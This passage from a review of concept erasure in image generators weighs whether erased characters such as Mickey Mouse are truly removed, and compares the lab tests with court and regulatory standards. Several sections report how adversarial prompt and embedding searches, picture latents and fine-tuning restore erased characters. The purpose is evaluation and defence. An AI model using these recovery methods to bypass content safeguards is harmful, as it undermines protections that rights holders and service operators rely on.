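Here $\hat{x}^l_{hw}$ and $\hat{y}^l_{hw}$ are the network's normalised features at one position in layer $l$, $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the layer's height and width, and the weights $w_l$ are learned from human judgements of similarity. Identical pictures score 0.

Everyone agrees that LPIPS should be low for characters who are meant to survive. For prompts that name the target, papers want opposite things. *Erase but Preserve*, the study of learned anchors, treats a low score as good, because the scene should stay as it was while the character changes. Han and colleagues treat a high score as good, because it shows that the target's picture has changed. Their overall measure subtracts the average score of the survivors from the average score of the erased characters.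 These are their results after the removal of Snoopy from Stable Diffusion 1.4, from best to worst:

| Method | Overall | Snoopy (higher is better) | Average of Mickey, SpongeBob and Pikachu (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuMo | 0.425 | 0.497 | 0.07 |
| SPM | 0.329 | 0.372 | 0.04 |
| UCE | 0.223 | 0.503 | 0.28 |
| ESD-x | 0.180 | 0.550 | 0.37 |
| MACE | 0.169 | 0.460 | 0.29 |

DuMo has an LPIPS score of 0.497 for Snoopy, and the learned anchors scored 0.505 on their own 80 characters. Both count as good results, DuMo's because it is well above SPM's 0.372 and the learned anchors' because it is well below the 0.693 of their closest rival, TraSCE. Anyone who combines LPIPS figures from several papers in one table has to check whether higher or lower is better in each paper.

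Rewarding a large change on the target's prompts is flawed because replacing Snoopy and his entire surroundings with grey noise would score very well. It also fits poorly with DuMo's design, which aims to remove the character's details and keep the layout. The denoiser in Stable Diffusion 1.4 first condenses the latent and then expands it again, and skip connections carry features directly from the first half to the second. Earlier research had found that skip connections mostly carry detail, while the main path carries the picture's structure. DuMo therefore adds its corrections only to the skip connections.

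An experiment by Han and colleagues shows the conflict. Their complete method adds a second stage that adjusts the strength of the corrections for each layer and period of the denoising. When they erased Van Gogh's style, this stage worsened their own overall score from 0.426 to 0.358, mainly because the target's pictures changed less. They kept the stage because it preserved the structure of the pictures better.

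Reading LPIPS the other way, with lower scores as better, is also flawed because a method that does nothing gets a perfect score. *Erase but Preserve* guards against this by also reporting detection rates. But even a perfect removal has to change the pixels where the character stood, so the score depends partly on whether the prompts produce a large Mickey in the foreground or a tiny one on the horizon.

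A tester could resolve the disagreement by marking the character's outline in the base model's picture and scoring the two regions separately. LPIPS should be low outside the outline, while a detection rate is more informative inside it than any measure of change. Shadows, reflections and anything the character was holding would still be hard to assign to either region, and a smaller replacement would uncover background that the base model never drew.

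### Does a franchise's style survive?

If the law protects Snoopy but not the manner of drawing, a model with Snoopy erased should still be able to draw a new dog in the thin, slightly shaky lines of *Peanuts*. None of the tests in this section checks that directly. The style results in HUB, *SPEED*, *RASteer* and *DuMo* concern painters such as Van Gogh, whose styles the researchers either erase or compare with those of other painters. The Snoopy test measures Mickey and Pikachu, each drawn in the style of a different franchise.

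The nearest thing to evidence is a set of example pictures in *SPEED*, made with two popular variants of Stable Diffusion from prompts that combine Snoopy with Van Gogh's style. When Li and colleagues erased only Snoopy, the background kept its Van Gogh look, and when they erased only Van Gogh, Snoopy stayed. But the model could easily learn Van Gogh's style separately from Snoopy, because the style has its own name and appears in many pictures without him, whereas the style of *Peanuts* nearly always appears with him.

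Researchers could test this directly by prompting the erased model for other subjects in the franchise's style, such as "a cat drawn in the style of the *Peanuts* comic strip". Raters would see the results mixed with the base model's and say whether each picture contains Snoopy and whether it looks like *Peanuts*. The base model may well add Snoopy unprompted, so the comparison should use only its pictures without him. Charlie Brown would make a good second subject because he shares the style but not Snoopy's outline.

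Without such a test, the loss of a style can pass unnoticed. Suppose a model given the prompt "Snoopy holding an umbrella in the rain" produces a photograph of a beagle under an umbrella. The judge would not detect Snoopy, HUB's questions would confirm that the umbrella and the rain are present, and Han and colleagues' measure would give the large change a better score. LPIPS and SSIM as *Erase but Preserve* uses them would show that the image had changed, but not whether the change was in the dog or in the drawing style.

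## Whether the character is gone or only hidden

If an edited generator draws a field mouse when prompted with "Mickey Mouse", it may have lost the ability to draw Mickey. Or the edit may only have broken the link between his name and his appearance. In that case, the weights still hold what is needed to draw him, and a different input or further training could make the generator draw him again.

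Tests with ordinary prompts can't distinguish these cases, because a diffusion model always draws something. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* that even a meaningless string of letters produces a coherent picture. The field mouse therefore shows only that this prompt no longer leads to Mickey.

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, express the problem in symbols. Erasure methods typically aim for

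$$p_\theta(x \in \mathcal{X}_{\text{target}} \mid c) = 0 \quad \text{for all } c \in \mathcal{C}_{\text{target}}$$

where $\mathcal{X}_{\text{target}}$ is the set of pictures that show the character and $\mathcal{C}_{\text{target}}$ is a limited set of prompts. If the character were really gone, the probability would be zero for every input and would stay there after small changes to the weights $\theta$. Nobody can try every input, so a failed attempt to recover Mickey rules out only the approach that the tester used.

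### Steering away from a concept or destroying it

Lu and colleagues distinguish two ways an erasure might work. In guidance-based avoidance, the prompt steers the denoising away from the concept, but the model can still draw it. In destruction-based removal, the model becomes unlikely to produce the concept whatever the input. Sen Sharma, Sarkar and colleagues had partly anticipated this idea in *Unlearning or Concealment?* (2024), where they examined models from the inside and found weaknesses in existing methods.

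Lu and colleagues tested seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using ten objects and three painters' styles but no characters. One method, gradient ascent, trains the model to do badly on pictures of the target. Kumari and colleagues had tried and abandoned it. Another, the task vector method, trains a copy of the model to draw the target better, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. A third, STEREO, repeatedly looks for inputs that still produce the target and erases them together.

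The table shows how often a classifier recognised the target in the generated images. For the third column, a program searched for an input that would make the erased model generate the target again. For the fourth, the base model started each image and the erased model finished it.

| Method | Name | Searched input | Unfinished picture | Unrelated concepts recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 52.2% |
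| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 75.0% |

All seven methods look nearly perfect when the prompt names the character. They differ widely on the searched inputs, where UCE reaches 71% and gradient ascent stays below 1%. But the most resistant models are also the most damaged. A model that can recognisably draw only half of the unrelated concepts may fail to draw the character for the same reason, so some of gradient ascent's success may come from general damage rather than targeted erasure.

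The two categories also overlap. The task vector model resisted the searches, but when Lu and colleagues gave it Van Gogh's *Starry Night* with part missing, it filled the gap recognisably. In some cases, extra randomness during generation brought back a church that the searches had failed to recover from models edited with gradient ascent and STEREO. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend using several kinds of test.

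The study also compared what the models drew in place of the character. Gradient ascent and the task vector method tended to produce one consistent replacement, while ESD produced varied pictures. In the study, a consistent replacement counts as a sign that the character has been destroyed, on the theory that the prompt still leads to where the character used to be and the model draws the nearest thing it can. This sign would be misleading for methods that train the model toward a chosen substitute, called an anchor. Concept Ablation trains a model to replace Snoopy with a dog, so the model should produce dogs consistently whether or not Snoopy is recoverable.

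Methods for making image classifiers forget may also hide information instead of removing it. According to *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, many of these methods appear to work mainly because the final layer no longer matches the features computed by earlier layers.

### Mickey Mouse and R2-D2

*SuMa* (Nguyen, Tran and Pham, 2025) provides the most direct evidence about characters. They erased Mickey Mouse, R2-D2 and Grumpy Cat separately from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. They then tested typical prompts containing the name and ran two automated searches for inputs that restore the erased character. The first search was limited to existing words and pieces of words, while the second could use any embedding, including those that correspond to no word.

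Here are the results for Mickey on Stable Diffusion 1.4. RACE, like AdvUnlearn, trains the model to resist prompts designed to bring the character back, and DUO trains it to prefer images with the character edited out. FID is measured on images generated from ordinary captions, and lower is better.

| Method | Name | Search among words | Unrestricted search | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 96% | 94% | 97% | 17.0 |
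| Concept Ablation | 0% | 89% | 96% | 18.7 |
| MACE | 0% | 93% | 95% | 17.0 |
| DUO | 5% | 89% | 93% | 18.4 |
| RACE | 0% | 7% | 97% | 24.4 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0% | 3% | 97% | 18.7 |
| STEREO | 0% | 8% | 1% | 27.3 |
| SuMa | 0% | 19% | 19% | 22.5 |

Models edited with Concept Ablation or MACE never drew Mickey when prompted with his name, but the unrestricted search recovered him almost as often as it did from the original model. Results for R2-D2 were similar, with the search succeeding at least 93% of the time against every method except STEREO (5%) and SuMa (14%).

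Nguyen and colleagues argue that this happens because a concept occupies a region of the embedding space rather than a single point. In their experiments, erasing one embedding also disabled others whose cosine similarity to it was above about 0.6, but embeddings with a similarity of only 0.3 to 0.4 could still produce the concept. After they erased two well-separated embeddings, the unrestricted search still succeeded 85% of the time. Erasing three reduced this to 3%.

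SuMa therefore collects several embeddings $u_j$ that produce the character and adds the following penalty to Concept Ablation's training:

$$\sum_j \lVert W'u_j - P\,W'u_j \rVert^2$$

Here $W'$ is an edited cross-attention matrix, and $P$ projects onto the space of a similar but more general concept, such as a robot for R2-D2. The penalty is zero when every $W'u_j$ lies in that space.

SuMa damages ordinary pictures less than STEREO does, but it only partly succeeds in removing Mickey. Nguyen and colleagues count a search as defeated if it succeeds less than 20% of the time, and against SuMa it succeeded 19% of the time. The three targets in this group also needed more training than objects or celebrities, and removing them reduced picture quality more. Nguyen and colleagues did not test Minnie, so a removal limited to Mickey could get the same score as one that also removed Minnie.

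Recovering Mickey doesn't prove that the model had retained the complete character, either. A generator never trained on pictures of him may still be able to draw round ears, white gloves and red shorts, and a search guided by such pictures could combine them. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that something like this happened with celebrities, since some recovered embeddings produced the person in the edited model but not in the original.

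A good control would be a generator trained without the character. If the same recovery method produced the character just as easily from that generator, the erased model would have kept nothing that makes recovery easier. Lu, Nguyen and their colleagues compare erased models with the original, which shows how much of the ability returns but not how much survived the erasure.

### Pictures and learned embeddings as input

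Many image generators accept inputs other than text. The benchmark *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025; WACV 2026) tests two of them. One is an embedding learned from reference pictures, which people normally use to make a generator draw their own dog or a particular product. The other is a noisy latent computed from an existing picture, which image editing programs use as a starting point.

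The tests covered three methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and ten everyday categories, such as cats and trucks, but again no characters. An object detector checked the pictures. "With access" means the tester used the erased model's weights to prepare the input, and "without access" means the tester prepared it on the unedited model.

| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
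| Text optimised to restore the target | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Learned embedding, without access | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Learned embedding, with access | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Latent from a picture, without access | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Latent from a picture, with access | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

When prompted with the target's name, the unedited model drew the target in 96.1% of images. Receler holds up well against adversarial prompts and embeddings learned elsewhere, but not against latents computed from images.

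Weng and colleagues conclude that the methods mostly disrupt the connection between text and picture. The learned embeddings are better evidence for this than the latents, because a latent computed from a photograph of a truck already contains information about that truck. The last two rows also use an empty prompt, so the model may be reconstructing the picture it was given. In the tests with access to the weights, naming the target in the prompt lowered the rates, but they stayed above 50%. The edit evidently still weakens the model's response to the name, even when the picture input favors the target.

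Reconstruction matters in practice for a service that lets users upload pictures, since a user could upload Mickey and ask for a new background. But it isn't good evidence that the weights still contain him. Weng and colleagues' remedy, IRECE, finds the part of the latent associated with the target and replaces it with noise during generation. In tests with access to the weights and an empty prompt, IRECE cut the rate for picture latents to 35.1% with ESD, 42.2% with Receler and 54.4% with UCE. Anyone running downloaded weights could leave IRECE out.

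### Characters that return by accident

A character can also come back when nobody is trying to recover it. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) erased Iron Man from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven methods and then trained the models on nine other characters, including Gandalf, Simba and Luigi. They used a vision-language model to check for Iron Man before and after this training. In a separate test, they erased 100 celebrities together and then trained on ten others.

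George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with Pikachu for *The Illusion of Unlearning*. They trained erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on ten other concepts in turn, with 50 pictures of each. To keep the target out of these pictures, they used negative prompts and screened the pictures with a classifier. The table shows how often the judges found each target. EraseDiff is another method that retrains the model.

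| Method | Iron Man, before | Iron Man, after | Celebrities, before | Celebrities, after | Pikachu, before | Pikachu, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0% | 10% | 14% | 95% | 0% | 39% |
| MACE | 10% | 27% | 4% | 39% | 3% | 24% |
| EraseDiff | 0% | 37% | 0% | 69% | – | – |
| UCE | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0% | 2% |

This is better evidence of concealment than a search guided by pictures of the target, because the new training didn't show the models what Iron Man or Pikachu looks like. The Iron Man figures are rough, though. They come from five short prompts, and Suriyakumar and colleagues give MACE's 27% a margin of 17 points. Their table has no rate for the unedited model. Pikachu's return is easier to interpret because the unedited model drew him every time.

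On Stable Diffusion 2.1, Iron Man reappeared in 17% of pictures after erasure with SDD, but in none after erasure with ESD or UCE. Suriyakumar and colleagues didn't test larger groups of characters, because erasing more than one character badly damaged the ones they wanted to keep.

Some targets even returned in response to prompts for something else. After further training, a model drew a car, one of the erased objects, when prompted for an aeroplane. If characters behave the same way, a tester who checks only prompts about Mickey could miss him in pictures of other things.

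Training on Luigi can bring back Mario, probably because of the same overlap that causes over-erasure. In the earlier example with a cosine similarity of 0.8, the edit that moves Mickey's output by $\Delta$ also moves Minnie's by $0.8\Delta$. If someone later trains the model until it draws Minnie correctly again, the smallest correction moves her output back by $0.8\Delta$ and Mickey's by $0.8 \times 0.8\Delta = 0.64\Delta$. This undoes almost two-thirds of Mickey's removal, even though the training used no pictures of him. If the original edit had not changed Minnie's output, the correction would not have been needed.

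Suriyakumar and colleagues analyse a simplified linear model and derive a lower bound on how strongly new training pushes the weights back towards an erased concept:

$$\lVert P_C \nabla L_t \rVert \geq 2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}$$

Here $\nabla L_t$ is the gradient of the training loss at noise level $t$, $P_C$ keeps only its part in the erased directions, $1-\alpha_t$ grows with the amount of noise, and $\gamma$ measures how far the new training's directions overlap with the erased ones. They conclude that any overlap makes some return of the erased concept inevitable, which is a stronger claim than the bound supports. Because $\gamma$ is a smallest eigenvalue, it falls to zero if even one direction of the new training has no overlap with the erased concept, and the bound then doesn't guarantee any return.

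UCE's results show why durability and complete removal need separate tests. Unrelated training barely affected UCE's erasures of characters and celebrities, yet UCE was the easiest of Lu and colleagues' seven methods to undo with a search. Suriyakumar and colleagues suspect that UCE's erasures are stable because it changes the cross-attention matrices directly and locally. The concept may still be in the model, but ordinary training doesn't restore access to it.

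### Released weights and hosted services

How much a hidden character matters depends on who can access the model's weights. Weng and colleagues call such access "rarely realistic", which is reasonable when a company keeps its erased model on its own servers. But if the company publishes the model, everyone who downloads it has full access, and any character they can recover from it is still being distributed, whatever the law decides about whether weights are a copy.

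Recovery can also be quick. Liu and Zhang briefly retrained models from which ten everyday objects had been erased, this time targeting the erased objects. With ESD, recognition of the objects rose from 0.5% to 77% or 47%, depending on the kind of training, compared with 75% for the unedited model. With UCE, it rose from 11% to 49% or 58%. Retraining for one object took less than seven minutes on a single graphics card.

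A company could reply that people can train Mickey into almost any open generator, including one that never contained him, and that the original Stable Diffusion is still available. On this view, the erasure succeeds if the published model doesn't draw Mickey until someone deliberately puts him back. The reply is weaker if recovering the character is much easier than teaching it from scratch, which the missing control would measure. It also doesn't cover users who bring a character back by accident. Suriyakumar and colleagues ask whether the developer must erase a concept permanently or whether responsibility passes to these users.

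For released weights, the relevant tests are therefore the unrestricted search in *SuMa*, the tests in *M-ErasureBench* that assume access to the model, Lu and colleagues' set of tests, and further training on both related and unrelated pictures. Passing one of these is not enough, since AdvUnlearn blocks nearly every search limited to words but almost no unrestricted search.

Judging erasure by behaviour is easier to justify for a hosted service that accepts only text. If no realistic request produces Mickey, any traces of him left in the weights don't affect users. Names, descriptions and translations, as in *EMMA* and HUB, are the right starting point, and HUB's optimised prompts recovered few characters from models edited with Receler or UCE. *SuMa* applies a harsher test by searching among words, using the erased model's weights to find text that a user would have to discover some other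 way. This test is still worth running on a popular service, because one person can find a working prompt and thousands can copy it.

If the service also accepts pictures or learned embeddings, the tests in *M-ErasureBench* that assume no access to the model's weights are also relevant. An erased character can also return by accident when a host updates its model. A company that erases Iron Man in January and trains on new pictures in March needs to repeat its tests after that training.

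Some hosts may prefer an erasure they can reverse. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports that training a small add-on restored Van Gogh's style in most of six erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4. With the paper's own method, CeFlune, the style was absent from 99% of pictures before this training and present in all of them afterwards. With AdvUnlearn, it was still absent from 72.5% after the training. The paper suggests that easy restoration could be useful when the requirement to erase something changes. It would be a serious drawback in a model that anyone can download.

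## What courts, regulators and studios would accept as removal

Researchers report erasure as a rate, but courts and regulators have so far set standards without numerical thresholds. Most of these standards apply to a company's whole service, including its filters, not just the model.

### Every prompt related to Ultraman

The strictest standard comes from a February 2024 ruling by the Guangzhou Internet Court on pictures of Ultraman, the giant hero of a Japanese science fiction franchise. The defendant's website, called Tab in the published judgment, sent paying members' prompts to another company's image generator. The franchise's Chinese licensee found that the prompt "Ultraman" produced the character and "Ultraman with long hair" produced him with long hair. According to KWM's *China's First Case on AIGC Output Infringement*, the court held that the website had both copied the character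 and made unauthorised adaptations, which kept some of his original features and added new ones. By that standard, a removal method would fail if the generator still produced a recognisable Ultraman with different hair.

After the licensee sued, the company blocked the word "Ultraman" and any phrase containing it. Wolters Kluwer's *"Awaken, the warrior of light" What lessons can we learn from Ultraman?* explains that this wasn't enough because users could still get the pictures with related terms such as "Tiga", the name of a character in the series. The court told the company to go further, until prompts related to Ultraman no longer produced pictures substantially similar to the protected ones. The Chinese text of the judgment refers to users who enter such prompts in normal use. This seems to cover nicknames and ordinary descriptions, but probably not odd strings of text found by a search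 program.

The licensee also asked the court to make the company delete Ultraman from its training data. The court refused because the company hadn't trained the model, which leaves open what it would have ordered a developer to do.

Taken literally, the order allows no failures at all, and no finite number of non-infringing pictures can prove that a service complies. The court was more lenient about money, awarding RMB 10,000 (about €1,270) of the RMB 300,000 that the licensee wanted. Wolters Kluwer lists the company's partly successful blocking among the reasons. The court also warned against overburdening a young industry, but it faulted the company for three omissions unrelated to what a model can draw: it had no channel for complaints, didn't warn users about other people's rights, and didn't label its pictures as AI-generated.

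In a second Ultraman case, users had added the character themselves. CMS's *Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development Co. Ltd. v Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology* describes a platform whose users could upload pictures of a character, train a model on them and generate more. Hogan Lovells reports that in September 2024 the Hangzhou Internet Court held the platform liable for contributing to infringement because it had helped people produce consistent pictures of Ultraman for commercial gain. An appeal court upheld the ruling that December.

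Erasing Ultraman from the platform's base model would not have solved this problem if users could train him back in. Suriyakumar and colleagues had asked whether responsibility passes to users who bring a character back. In China, at least, a host that supplies the training tools can remain partly responsible, though the limits are still unclear. Ma, Xu and Wu (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, discuss the Guangzhou judgment and others from Zhejiang and Shanghai, and ask whether AI platforms can use the "safe harbour" rule, which protects internet services from some liability for what their users do.

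### The European code of practice

The European Union requires less under its AI Act. Providers of general-purpose AI models, which can include large text-to-image models, must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025.

Companies that sign the copyright chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to prevent their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing manner. They also agree to prohibit infringing uses in their terms of service, or to warn against them in the documentation if the model is open source, and to give copyright owners a contact point for complaints. Under the AI Act's timetable, the European Commission could begin enforcing the underlying duties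 in August 2026.

The code requires companies to take suitable measures, not to guarantee the result. A company could comply even if its model occasionally produced Mario, although the code sets no threshold for how often is too often. Over-erasure could also matter, because a safeguard that stopped a model from drawing plumbers and bananas would be hard to defend as "proportionate".

The phrase about reproducing training content fits a copied film frame better than a new picture of Mario. A lawyer could argue that the new picture still reproduces the character in the training data, but the code doesn't settle the point.

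The commitment applies to the model whether the company uses it in its own service or supplies it to others. Erasure is therefore more useful to companies that release their weights, because the filters on their websites aren't included in the release.

### What the studios want from Midjourney

Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are asking for something between the Chinese and European standards. Their complaints involve characters such as Yoda, Bart Simpson, Superman, Scooby-Doo and Bugs Bunny. *Lawsuit filed by Disney & Universal against Midjourney* (Radel-Cormann, 2025) quotes the prompt "Chewbacca, screenshot from movie". That prompt practically asks for a frame of the film, so it tests for near-exact copying as well as for the character. The vaguer prompt "animated toys", also in the complaint, is closer to the indirect prompts that researchers use.

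The order the studios want covers pictures and video, but it doesn't specify a method of protection or a maximum failure rate. The studios argue that Midjourney could protect their characters because it already has controls against violence and nudity. Their lead lawyer, David Singer, has said they want to stop the company from copying their films and programmes, not to close it, according to *Midjourney*, a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026).

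According to Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation*, Midjourney responds that its model learns patterns and techniques much as an artist does, and that it can't actively police tens of millions of users. It relies on copyright owners to notify it. The Guangzhou court also wanted owners to have a way to complain, but it wanted the pictures prevented as well.

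The Warner Bros. suit also seeks damages. Piracy Monitor's *Warner Bros. Discovery sues Midjourney AI platform provider for massive copyright infringement* reports that the alternative to proving actual losses is up to $150,000 for each infringed work. Because these awards are per work, a thousand pictures of Batman from one film don't mean a thousand awards. A model that occasionally draws each of 50 characters may therefore be a bigger financial risk than one that constantly draws a single character. In this respect, He and colleagues' count of characters reflects the company's financial risk better than a percentage of pictures does, although several characters can belong to the same work.

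Midjourney's main defence is fair use, which allows some copying without a licence. Grant lists the factors US courts weigh: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the original's market. Midjourney argues that if the studios train AI on other people's work, this shows the industry considers such training fair. It also accuses them of "unclean hands", meaning they can't complain about conduct they also engage in.

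Erasure could indirectly help a fair use defence, because a generator that can't draw Darth Vader is less likely to compete with Disney's own pictures of him. A ruling on text models offers some precedent. In June 2025, a US judge found that Anthropic's training of its Claude models on books was fair use, but the plaintiffs had not claimed that any infringing text reached users. Anthropic had put filters between the model and its users, so the model itself didn't have to be incapable of reproducing the books. The result might be different for a company whose users can get protected characters by typing their names.

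In June 2026 a judge limited what the studios had to disclose about their own use of AI to material aimed at consumers. Сизов reports that Midjourney is challenging this limit and also wants every prompt the studios typed into its generator and the results, not just those that produced the pictures they complain about. Without the unsuccessful prompts, nobody can tell whether 50 pictures of Darth Vader took 50 attempts or 5,000. The number of attempts may matter little for liability, since a single copy can infringe, but it could matter a good deal when a court decides which safeguards to order.

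On 29 September 2026, Magistrate Judge A. Joel Richlin approved an agreement on Midjourney's training data, according to PayAuthors. Midjourney must copy all the images and videos used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model into cloud storage controlled by the studios' lawyers and experts. It must include the captions, metadata and any stored embeddings. A named person must declare under penalty of perjury that nothing is missing, and the studios can question that person.

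The order should help show what the models learned from, though it doesn't decide whether Midjourney infringed. The studios' experts will be able to look for pictures of each character and count how often other words appear with its name in the captions, as He and colleagues did with LAION. With Midjourney's own captions, the studios could probably find better indirect prompts than an outsider could.

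The court also has yet to decide how far Midjourney is responsible for what its users do. In July 2026 Midjourney asked it to reject the studios' claim of contributory infringement, citing the Supreme Court's March decision in a case against the internet provider Cox. The studios reply that this decision still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. The motion was undecided in mid-October. If Midjourney wins it, the studios can still pursue their claim that the company itself makes and distributes the copies.

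Marketing could matter to such claims as well. The studios are also suing MiniMax, a Chinese company that advertised its Hailuo generator as "a Hollywood studio in your pocket". A low detection rate wouldn't help a company much if it advertised the characters its generator could still produce.

### When clean pictures may not be enough

All these standards concern a generator's output. Meeting them may not be enough if the weights themselves are legally a copy, and two European rulings from November 2025 suggest opposite answers to that question.

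In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the music rights manager GEMA showed the Munich Regional Court that simple prompts made ChatGPT reproduce the lyrics of nine German songs. OpenAI argued that its models store no particular texts, only what they have learned from the training data as a whole. The court found that the models' parameters contained the lyrics in reproducible form, and that this counted as a copy even though the lyrics weren't stored as readable text. It also found that the exception for text and data mining didn't apply, because keeping the lyrics in the model went beyond analysing them. The ruling was open to appeal.

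*Getty Images v. Stability AI*, decided a week earlier by the High Court in London, involved Stable Diffusion. Getty argued that Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the United Kingdom when it made the model available there. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could in principle be an infringing copy, but only if it contained, or had once contained, a copy of the work. The claim failed because Stable Diffusion's weights had never contained one. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on this issue.

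The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the facts differed. In Munich, the model reproduced the lyrics in response to simple requests. In London, Getty didn't claim that the weights contained its photographs, so the judge didn't have to decide what would follow if they did. Her reasoning might not protect a model if someone could show that it reproduces a work.

Getty dropped its claim about generated pictures before the trial ended, partly because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced Getty's examples. That gave Getty most of what it could have won on the claim. Blocking those prompts is much less than the Guangzhou court required, because other wordings might still produce similar pictures. This suggests that what counts as removal in practice can depend on what the claimant asks for.

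Characters don't fit either case neatly, because a court can compare a lyric with an output line by line, while Mario looks different in every picture. A court that accepted that a model's weights can contain a copy of a character would still have to decide how hard the character must be to recover before it no longer counts as being in the model.

The Munich court relied on outputs from simple prompts. An edited model may draw no Mickeys from such prompts and still produce him when somebody searches for the right embedding, as Nguyen and colleagues found with Concept Ablation and MACE. Under the court's reasoning, those images would be evidence that the weights contain him. A developer's lawyers would presumably reply that the search supplied much of the picture. Nobody can tell how much it supplied without running the same search on a control generator that was never trained on Mickey.

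The remedy a court could order also depends on whether the outputs or the weights infringe. A service with infringing outputs can add filters. But US law allows a judge to order the destruction of infringing copies, so if weights counted as copies, a developer might have to retrain or withdraw a model even if none of its outputs infringed.

### VN.ai's test of 15 generators

In October 2026 VN.ai, a start-up that checks AI generators for copyright problems, published its first quarterly report. According to *Midjourney возглавила антирейтинг нейросетей по нарушению авторских прав голливудских студий*, an article on the Russian film site Фильм Про, VN.ai tested 15 popular models and found that Midjourney v8.1 generated Hollywood studios' characters most often. All 15, including Google's Nano Banana and ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, generated protected characters at least once when the prompt didn't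 name them.

"At least once" is a very low bar. Suppose that each model received 1,000 such prompts and drew a protected character in only one picture out of 200. The chance that all 15 would fail at least once is

$$\big(1 - 0.995^{1000}\big)^{15} \approx 0.90$$

So the result would be likely even if all the models were quite good at avoiding characters. Фильм Про's account omits the number of prompts and the judge's error rate, so readers can't tell whether a generator failed constantly or only once. VN.ai also has an interest in alarming results, because its business depends on companies believing they need this kind of test.

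The basic finding is still believable. Wang, Chen and colleagues found in *How to Evaluate and Mitigate IP Infringement in Visual Generative AI?* (2025) that descriptive details alone could make leading generators produce close likenesses of protected characters. Hoag and colleagues reported a rate of more than a quarter for prompts without a name, though this also covers celebrities and logos. Their figure is more informative than VN.ai's, which is not a rate.

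VN.ai also measured "brand safety", meaning whether a generator puts famous characters into scenes that could harm their owner's reputation, such as violent ones. Midjourney did this for 37% of text prompts, and MiniMax's H3 did it in 55% of cases when making videos from a starting picture. A filter for violent scenes could lower these percentages while the model went on drawing the same characters in cheerful scenes, so they don't measure how often a model reproduces copyrighted characters. Erasing a character should reduce both copying and harmful depictions, but the studies of erasure measure only whether the character appears.

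VN.ai's founder, Nelson Chu, thinks developers tolerate the characters because they attract paying users. If so, a better erasure method won't change much until lawsuits or agreements make the characters more expensive to keep.

### How ByteDance tightened Seedance

Pressure from studios over the video generator Seedance 2.0 led ByteDance to promise to "strengthen current safeguards", according to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily, even though the model was then available only as a limited test in China. After its release in February 2026, users had shared videos of Spider-Man, Darth Vader and SpongeBob. Ars Technica's *ByteDance backpedals after Seedance 2.0 turned Hollywood icons into AI "clip art"* (2026) reports that Disney and Paramount Skydance demanded that ByteDance stop. The Motion Picture Association (MPA), the trade group for the big Hollywood studios, sent its own letter, which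 also covered the image generator Seedream 5.0 Lite.

On 17 August ByteDance and the MPA announced a memorandum of understanding. MLex's *ByteDance, US MPA agree AI safeguards to protect film, TV intellectual property* (2026) says the memorandum covers the models offered through TikTok, the video editor CapCut and the creative platform Dreamina, and that both sides will keep cooperating as the technology changes. In the joint announcement, which Piracy Monitor reproduces, they say Seedance 2.5 and Seedream 5.0 Pro have better protection than the versions that prompted the letter.

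eWeek's *ByteDance, MPA Reach AI Copyright Agreement After Seedance Backlash* reports ByteDance's statement that the newer versions have stronger safeguards. That description is vague and could mean filters, different training data, an erasure or some combination. VN.ai provides some outside evidence. It found that Seedance had improved markedly after the studios' demands, but that Seedance 2.5 could still draw a protected character without being given its name.

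The MPA was therefore willing to sign an agreement while the generator still had some failures. This suggests that studios may accept steady improvement from a company that cooperates, while demanding much more in court from one that doesn't. It doesn't mean that the MPA's members consider those failures lawful or have given up the right to sue.

### Matching the standards to the measurements

Each of these standards corresponds to a different set of laboratory tests:

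| Standard | What the company has to achieve | Closest laboratory test |
|---|---|---|
| Guangzhou judgment | No substantially similar pictures from prompts related to Ultraman | Detection rates for names, nicknames and descriptions |
| EU code | Suitable safeguards against infringing reproduction of training content | Detection rates before and after, along with tests for over-erasure |
| Studios' demand to Midjourney | A service with measures against copying | Tests of the whole service, including its filters |
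| ByteDance's agreement | Continued cooperation and better safeguards | The same prompts on successive versions |
| Munich judgment | No protected works recoverable from the weights | Searches for inputs that bring the target back, and further training |

A company that runs its own service can use these tests fairly directly. For the Guangzhou standard, the most useful result would be the detection rate over thousands of varied prompts with the filters on, as users experience the service. Most published erasure results come from models without filters, so they show how often filters would still need to block the character rather than how often a customer would receive it.

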